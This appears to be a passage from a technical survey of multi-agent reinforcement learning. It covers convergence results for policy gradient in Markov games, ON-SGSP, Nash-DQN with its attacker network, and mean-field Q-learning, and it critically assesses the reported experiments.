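For example, a driver who stays instead of leaving when the other leaves gains 1 (7 instead of 6), and Φ also rises by 1. The slope of each player's payoff in its own probabilities equals the slope of Φ in those probabilities, so Φ rises when all players take small steps at the same time. Because Φ keeps rising, the players can't circle. In Chicken, they almost always end at one of the two equilibria in which one driver stays, and the starting point determines which. When equilibria differ in quality, the players may end at a worse one.

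The condition concerns total rewards. A Markov game may fail it even if the immediate payoffs in every state have a potential, because the players may want to reach different states next.

In *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, Etesami (2026) surveys the convergence rates. With exact gradients, independent policy gradient finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in about 1/ε² rounds. A variant called natural policy gradient needs about 1/ε rounds if the best action in each state is clearly better than the rest. Learning takes longer when the gradients are estimated from samples. Barakat and colleagues' method needs about 1/ε⁴ samples from a simulator, or 1/ε⁵ from ordinary play, for games in which players may also have goals that aren't sums of rewards, such as visiting all states evenly.

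Etesami's own results apply to players who see only their own costs, in games where Φ matches each player's gains up to an error α. If the players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the average exploitability over T rounds falls like T^(−1/4), apart from errors that more play doesn't remove, such as one due to α. If they update after every step, it falls like T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as much play.

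### Equilibria that attract and equilibria that repel

Without a potential function, the known guarantees depend on the equilibrium. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria in General Stochastic Games*, study strict equilibria, which are deterministic and where any change in one player's policy immediately lowers that player's payoff. In a matrix game like the Stag Hunt, each player's action at a strict equilibrium is strictly better than its alternatives. If the second hunter chooses stag with probability y, the first gets 4y from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so the first hunter's gradient points towards stag whenever y is above 3/4. If both hunters start above 3/4, they converge to stag, and if both start below it, they converge to hare.

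Giannou and colleagues proved that, in general-sum games with random episode lengths, players who start close enough to a strict equilibrium and estimate their policy gradients from single episodes converge to it with a probability that can be made as high as desired. With a small change to the projection step, they reach it exactly after a finite number of episodes, despite noisy estimates, because the gradient keeps pushing their policies toward the equilibrium, which lies at a corner of the policy space where every action probability is 0 or 1.

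They also prove convergence for a wider class, the second-order stationary equilibria, where the squared distance after n episodes falls like 1/√n. They admit it isn't easy to construct a member of this class that is not strict, so the practical gain may be small. The theorem does not specify how large the attracting region is. It also gives no guarantee for games such as matching pennies or the NoSDE games, which have no deterministic equilibrium.

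Players using gradient descent move away from some Nash equilibria even when they start nearby. Suppose one player chooses a number x to minimize x²/2 + 2xy, while the other chooses y to minimize y²/2 + 2xy. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. But at x = 0.1 and y = −0.1, the first player reduces its loss by raising x and the second reduces its loss by lowering y, so both move away from the equilibrium. They converge to it only if they start with x equal to y.

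Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, found the same behaviour in a standard model from control engineering. The state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that changes linearly with the players' controls, and each player tries to minimise a quadratic function of the state and its own control. The only resting points are again Nash equilibria. Yet in some of these games, players who start at a random point near the equilibrium, however close, fail to converge to it with probability 1. Such games were easy to generate, and in simulations the players settled into cycles with no apparent relation to the equilibrium.

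Etesami cites a later result by Hambly and co-authors showing that natural policy gradient does converge to an equilibrium if the game has a fixed number of steps and enough random noise disturbs the system. So the method doesn't always fail in this model, but a designer has to check the game before relying on it.

### ON-SGSP and its comparison with Nash Q-learning

In *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014) make the far stronger claim that their algorithm, ON-SGSP, converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in every finite discounted general-sum game, as long as all players use it and every state stays reachable under all policies.

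The algorithm comes from an optimisation problem. Let qᵢ(s, a) be the value of player i's own action a, given the others' policies. The problem is to minimise

Σ (vᵢ(s) − Σ πᵢ(a | s) qᵢ(s, a)), with the outer sum over players and states and the inner one over player i's actions

subject to qᵢ(s, a) ≤ vᵢ(s) for every action. The minimum is zero, and it occurs exactly at the Nash equilibria. Ordinary descent can get stuck at other local minima, so Prasad and colleagues designed a special direction. After each step of play, a learner does the following:

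1. For every player j, it computes the surprise δⱼ = rⱼ + γvⱼ(s′) − vⱼ(s) and moves vⱼ(s) a little in that direction.
2. It updates a running average, ξ, of the sum of all players' surprises after its own action.
3. It changes that action's probability π by a small step times √π times |δᵢ|, upwards if ξ is positive and downwards if ξ is negative.

The PPAD-hardness of finding a stationary Nash equilibrium doesn't by itself contradict the claim, because a method may converge in every game and still take exponentially long in some. Prasad and colleagues state that no convergence rate is known. The result of Zinkevich and colleagues doesn't contradict the claim either, because ON-SGSP stores policies as well as values. Prasad and colleagues concede that the policies could in principle converge to an unstable resting point that isn't an equilibrium, and they disturb the policies from time to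 time to prevent this.

A more serious problem appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Defecting always raises a player's own payoff but lowers the total, from 6 to 5 or from 5 to 2. Because Step 3 takes its direction from the total, both players move away from mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium, and learn to cooperate. The convergence proof assumes that the sum of surprises is positive whenever an unused action would benefit a player, but here the sum is negative, so the theorem appears to be false as stated. In a zero-sum game the surprises sum to zero, which leaves the rule with no direction to follow.

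When all players receive the same reward, the sum of their surprises has the same sign as each player's own surprise, so the difficulty disappears. The large experiment gave two agents on a 30-by-30 grid (810,000 states) the same reward, which was higher the closer together they were.

| Method | Steps of play | Where the agents ended up | Time for 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON-SGSP | 20 million | within a 4-by-4 area | 42 minutes |
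| Nash Q-learning | 50 million | within an 8-by-8 area, still changing | nearly 50 hours |
| Friend-Q | 30,000 | within an 8-by-8 area in a corner | 33 minutes |

The running times are good evidence that computing an equilibrium at every step is slow, since Nash Q-learning took about 70 times as long as ON-SGSP. The distances are weaker evidence about convergence. With up to 25 joint actions per state, a Nash Q-learner must fill about 20 million entries per player, so 50 million steps give each entry two or three updates. ON-SGSP needs only a value for each player and a few probabilities in each state. Friend-Q converges in any game with a shared reward if it explores enough, but Prasad and colleagues say that it did not converge here.

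They also tested a small one-state game. Nash Q-learning failed to settle on an equilibrium in 95 of 100 runs, Friend-Q failed in 40, and ON-SGSP failed in none. These results are hard to interpret as a test of the theorem, because the step sizes listed for the experiments make the policies change faster than the values in the long run, and the theorem assumes the opposite.

### The two families side by side

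The table sets the main learning methods against each other. Each guarantee assumes enough exploration or that play keeps returning to every state.

| Method | What a learner sees | Main work per step | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | own reward, both actions | one linear program | Q-values, in zero-sum games |
| Nash Q-learning | all rewards and actions | one stage-game equilibrium | Q-values, under strict conditions on the stage games |
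| Decentralized Q-learning | own reward and action | a few sums | values and average policies, in zero-sum games |
| Optimistic gradient with slow values | own reward and action | one projection per player | current policies, in zero-sum games |
| Gradient with unequal steps | own reward and action | one projection per player | the slower player's policy, in zero-sum games |
| Independent policy gradient | own reward and action | one projection per player | policies, in potential games and near strict equilibria |

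Decentralized Q-learning is value-based but resembles the policy-based methods in every column, so the methods divide more sharply by whether they solve each stage game outright or let repeated play solve it. Solving it outright requires a table of joint actions and, in general-sum games, every player's rewards. Repeated play requires neither and takes less computation, but its data are useful only for the policies that produced them. Minimax-Q can learn even from old games against opponents who have since changed, whereas a gradient estimated against an opponent's old policy may point the wrong way. This is why most of the guarantees for policy-based methods assume that all players run the same algorithm.

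Prasad and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that no uncoupled learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every general-sum game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. Independent policy gradient is uncoupled, so better proofs could not remove the need for restrictions such as a potential or a nearby strict equilibrium. Nash Q-learning avoids this obstacle by observing everyone's rewards, but it still has to choose among equilibria and handle payoffs that change abruptly.

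## What happens when tables are replaced by neural networks?

A table needs an entry for every state, which limits it to small games. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, so a game on it could in principle have about 10³⁰⁸ states. A neural network instead computes Q-values from a description of the state. Training it on one state also changes its estimates for similar states, so it can give sensible values for states that never came up in training. This makes large games feasible, but the convergence proofs for tables no longer apply.

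### Nash-DQN

The deep Q-network (DQN) is a standard neural version of single-player Q-learning. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends it to two-player zero-sum Markov games with an algorithm called Nash-DQN. The Nash value of a stage game in this setting is its minimax value, so Nash-DQN is a neural version of both Nash Q-learning and minimax-Q.

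The algorithm trains one network and keeps an older copy of it, the target network. Given a state, either network outputs a payoff matrix with one entry for each joint action. In the Atari experiments, each step of play goes as follows:

1. A solver computes an equilibrium of the trained network's matrix for the current state, and both players draw their actions from it. With probability ε, they act at random instead.
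2. The algorithm stores the state, joint action, reward and next state in a memory that holds 100,000 steps.
3. It draws 128 stored steps at random. For each one, the target network outputs a matrix for the next state s′, and the solver finds its minimax value.
4. The training target for that step is y = r + γ val Q(s′), or just r if the game ended there.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the trained network's weights to reduce the sum of (Q(s, a, b) − y)² over the 128 steps.
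6. After every 1,000 updates, the trained network replaces the target network.

For example, suppose the reward is 1, γ = 0.99, and the matrix at s′ is uneven matching pennies. The solver returns a value of 1/3, so the target is 1.33. Without the separate target network, every weight update would also change the targets.

The solver is the slow part. Ding and colleagues timed several solvers on random six-by-six games, and the one they chose took about 1.5 milliseconds per game on a laptop. Each training step requires solving 129 games, 128 for the batch and one for choosing actions. A full Atari run has up to 15 million steps, so solving games of this size one after another would take more than a month, though their server had 192 processor cores. A faster approximate solver was available, but they found that accuracy mattered, especially in long games.

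A 2021 program for the board game Diplomacy also trained a network on equilibrium values. Ding and colleagues point out that it required the game's transitions to be known and deterministic, whereas Nash-DQN learns from play alone.

### Training an attacker alongside

Random actions are a slow way to explore. Nash-DQN-Exploiter adds a second network whose job is to find weaknesses in the first player's policy. The first player still uses the equilibrium mixture μ from the main network, but the second player now picks the action that looks best against μ according to the attacker's network. The target for that network is

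r + γ min Σ μ(a | s′) Q̃(s′, a, b), summing over the first player's actions a, with the minimum over the second player's actions b

where Q̃ is the older copy of the attacker's network. This is ordinary Q-learning for the second player against a fixed μ, so Q̃ estimates what the first player would earn against a best response. The main network trains as before.

Suppose, in the example above, Q̃ agrees with the main network except that it values tails-tails at 0.4 instead of 1. The matcher shows heads a third of the time. By the attacker's estimates, this earns the matcher 0.33 if the opponent shows heads and −0.07 if it shows tails, so the attacker shows tails. The players then see tails-tails more often, and this is the entry on which the two networks disagree. After training, only the first player's policy is meant to be an equilibrium policy.

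### What the proofs cover

Nash-DQN turns into a table-based algorithm after four changes:

- the network has a separate weight for every state and joint action;
- every batch contains all the data so far;
- gradient descent continues until it reaches the minimum;
- the target network changes at every iteration.

The average of a set of targets minimizes the total squared distance to them, so each entry becomes the average observed reward plus γ times the average value of the observed next states. This is one round of value iteration on an estimated model. The same changes turn Nash-DQN-Exploiter into a table-based algorithm with an attacker.

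Ding and colleagues cite proofs that both table-based algorithms find an approximate equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps. But these proofs cover versions that explore with optimistic bonuses, as in optimistic Nash value iteration. Nash-DQN instead explores with random actions, which can take exponentially long even with a table.

Networks add a second difficulty, because fitting one state can spoil another. A well-known kind of example has two states and no rewards. The first state leads to the second, which leads to itself, so both values should be zero. Suppose that a network has a single weight w and gives the states the values w and 2w. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w in both states. The new weight w′ that minimises

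(w′ − 1.8w)² + (2w′ − 1.8w)²

is 1.08w, so each round of training moves the estimates 8% further from zero. With a table, each round would shrink the largest error by at least 10%.

Nash-DQN's networks are much more flexible than this one, but no theorem rules out similar behaviour. Some algorithms do have guarantees that cover neural networks, but according to Ding and colleagues, they rely on optimisation problems that are too hard to solve in practice.

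### The methods it competed against

Ding and colleagues compared their algorithms with four methods that improve whole policies without solving stage games. All four use DQN to train best responses. Rock-paper-scissors shows how the four methods differ.

- **Self-play**, as defined in these experiments, trains each player in turn against the other's latest policy. After rock come paper, scissors and rock again, so it cycles forever.
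- **Fictitious self-play** trains each player against an equal mixture of all the other's past policies.
- **Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP)** replaces that collection of policies with one extra network per player, which learns to imitate the player's own past behaviour. The opponent trains against this average.
- **Policy-space response oracles (PSRO)** keeps a growing list of policies for each player. It plays every pair against each other to fill in a payoff matrix, computes an equilibrium of that matrix, and trains a best response to the resulting mixture. Starting from rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium is then always paper, so it adds scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is the even mixture, and no new policy can beat it.

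These methods in effect treat a Markov game as a single matrix game in which every policy is an action. A game with six states, six actions and six steps has about 10²⁸ deterministic policies per player, while each of its stage games is six by six. Ding and colleagues argue that this makes policy-level methods slow, although these methods don't have to try every policy.

### Results on small random games

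The first tests used two randomly generated games. The small one had three states, three actions per player and three steps, and the large one had six of each. Exact best responses are easy to compute in such games, so exploitability could be measured exactly. When every method used tables, exploitability fell much faster for the two methods that solve stage games, particularly in the large game.

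The next test gave every method neural networks and 50,000 episodes of training. Ding and colleagues then froze each policy and trained a new DQN player, the attacker, against it for 30,000 episodes. The exploitability estimate is what the attacker earned above the value of the game. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports these estimates:

| Policy under attack | Small game | Large game |
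|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.448 | 1.239 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.379 | 0.694 |
| NFSP | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| PSRO | 0.134 | 0.569 |
| Nash-DQN | 0.096 | 0.017 |
| Nash-DQN-Exploiter | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Exact equilibrium | −0.027 | −0.082 |

The last row checks the attacker. A perfect attacker would score zero there on average, so this one was either slightly too weak or scored slightly low by chance.

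Each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes. In the small game, episode results have a standard deviation of about 1, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and Nash-DQN's lead over PSRO could be due to chance. Nash-DQN did learn faster there, reaching 0.109 after 10,000 episodes, while PSRO was still at 0.416 after 40,000. In the large game, Nash-DQN's lead over the best competitor is about six standard errors.

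### Results on video games

The larger tests used five two-player Atari games and Slime Volleyball. The networks read the console's memory, not the screen, and episodes stopped after 300 steps. Training again took 50,000 episodes, but the attackers trained for only 10,000. The score is the attacker's highest smoothed reward, and lower is better for the policy under attack. The 2022 paper gives these averages:

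| Game | Self-play | NFSP | PSRO | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN-Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 68.89 | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Nash-DQN has the lowest score in every game except Slime Volleyball. Adding the built-in attacker helped there but did worse than plain Nash-DQN in the other five games, so these results give little support to the idea that the attacker improves exploration.

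Ding's 2026 account gives different figures and describes them as results for the best-performing models. That description doesn't fit all of them, because self-play's score of 99.5 in Boxing is worse than its 2022 average. Nash-DQN still has the lowest score in the same five games.

The high scores are strong evidence, because a policy that loses to an attacker by a wide margin is exploitable. In Boxing, for example, self-play sometimes produced a player that hid in a corner. This might work against an opponent that had never met the tactic, but an attacker that learned to reach the corner won easily.

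The negative scores are weaker evidence. Because these games are symmetric, an attacker could average zero by copying the policy it faces, so true exploitability is never negative. The attacker that lost by 75 points in Boxing was far from a best response, and we can't infer from its score what a best response would have earned. A strong opponent may also be harder to learn against, because an attacker that keeps losing has few successes to learn from.

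Ding and colleagues acknowledged that their attackers were weaker than ideal ones, and repeated the attack on their own policies for 50,000 episodes in five of the games. The policies withstood the longer attack in every game except Double Dunk, where the shorter attack had failed. A still longer or different attack might therefore defeat some of the policies that survived.

### Many players: mean-field Q-learning

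Nash-DQN outputs one number per joint action, which is impossible with many players. Mean-field Q-learning, proposed by Yaodong Yang and co-authors in 2018, replaces the list of everyone's actions with an average over a player's neighbours. Suppose that player i's Q-value is an average of separate terms, one for each neighbour k:

Qᵢ(s, a) = average over k of qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aₖ)

If f(b) is the fraction of neighbours who choose action b, this equals

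Σ f(b) qᵢ(s, aᵢ, b), summing over actions b

If a player's values depend only on its own action and, linearly, on the fraction of other players choosing each action, then with ten players and ten actions each, the player needs 100 numbers per state instead of ten billion. A neural network can take the ten fractions as extra inputs.

The assumption is that neighbours are interchangeable and each affects the player separately. It fails if, for example, a player earns a point for matching its left neighbour but not its right one. When one neighbour chooses A and the other chooses B, the fraction choosing each action is one half either way, but the player's best action is whichever one its left neighbour chose.

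*Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* describes Yang's use of the approximation as empirical. It proves an error bound for a different problem, in which a few large coalitions compete and the members of each cooperate. In that problem, an equilibrium for infinitely large coalitions is an approximate equilibrium for finite ones. A coalition can gain at most on the order of 1/√N by deviating from it, where N is the size of the smallest coalition.

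The theorem also requires γ(1 + L) < 1, where L measures how strongly policies and transitions react to changes in the population. With γ = 0.9, L must be below about 0.11, so when players are patient, the theorem applies only if policies and transitions react very little to the population.

### Equilibrium solving against simpler learners

Nash-DQN works only for zero-sum games. In a general-sum game, a small change in the payoffs can cause a large change in the equilibrium payoff, so a tiny error in a network's output could cause a large error in a training target.

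Computation time also rises. The selector that Adalat and colleagues used ranks the equilibria that a solver returns, so the solver has to find more than one per stage game. In timings by Ding and colleagues, finding all equilibria of a six-by-six game took 0.75 seconds, about 500 times as long as finding one. This may help explain why table-based Nash Q-learning ran out of time on seven of their eight tasks.

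Simpler learners finished all eight. Some used independent policy gradient or independent Q-learning, and others added a prediction of how the other players would respond. For each task, Adalat and colleagues selected the learner whose most successful player reached its goal most often:

| Task | Selected learner | Players' success rates | Total gain found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard defends a goal from one intruder | Policy gradient with prediction | 98%, 2% | 0.000 |
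| Guard tries to catch one intruder | Policy gradient with prediction | 0%, 100% | 0.000 |
| Guard defends a goal from two intruders | Q-learning with prediction | 1%, 98%, 98% | 0.008 |
| Guard tries to catch two intruders | Independent Q-learning | 3%, 97%, 97% | 0.002 |
| Collecting coins of one's own colour first | Independent policy gradient | 51%, 50% | 0.044 |
| Repeated Stag Hunt | Nash Q-learning | 100%, 100% | 0.000 |
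| Harvesting apples without being zapped | Independent Q-learning | 82%, 61%, 0.1%, 0.5% | 0.206 |
| Claiming territory first | Independent Q-learning | 92%, 5% | 0.031 |

The last column comes from a search for profitable deviations. Adalat and colleagues froze all the players but one, trained that player a little longer with the same learning algorithm, and measured its gain. They did this for each player and added up the gains. They aimed for an equilibrium in which no single player could gain more than 0.05.

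They warn that small totals don't establish this. Several of the tests used only 32 episodes per player, so each measured gain can be uncertain by more than 0.5. The searches were also short. In the apple game, where a full episode lasts 1,000 steps, a player trained for only 1,536 more steps. A total above 0.05 doesn't prove failure either, since two players who could each gain 0.03 would produce a total of 0.06.

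Their data contain a profitable deviation that the search missed. In the task where a guard tries to catch one intruder, they calculated that the guard's minimax policy would succeed at least about 13% of the time, whatever the intruder did. The learned guard almost never succeeded, so it could have gained about 0.13 by switching to that policy. The guard probably had nothing to learn from, because it earns a reward only when it catches the intruder.

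The Stag Hunt also has a total of zero, but there the conclusion doesn't depend on the search. Each player reached its goal in at least 95.3% of episodes, with 95% confidence for both players together. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so no deviation could gain more than 0.047.
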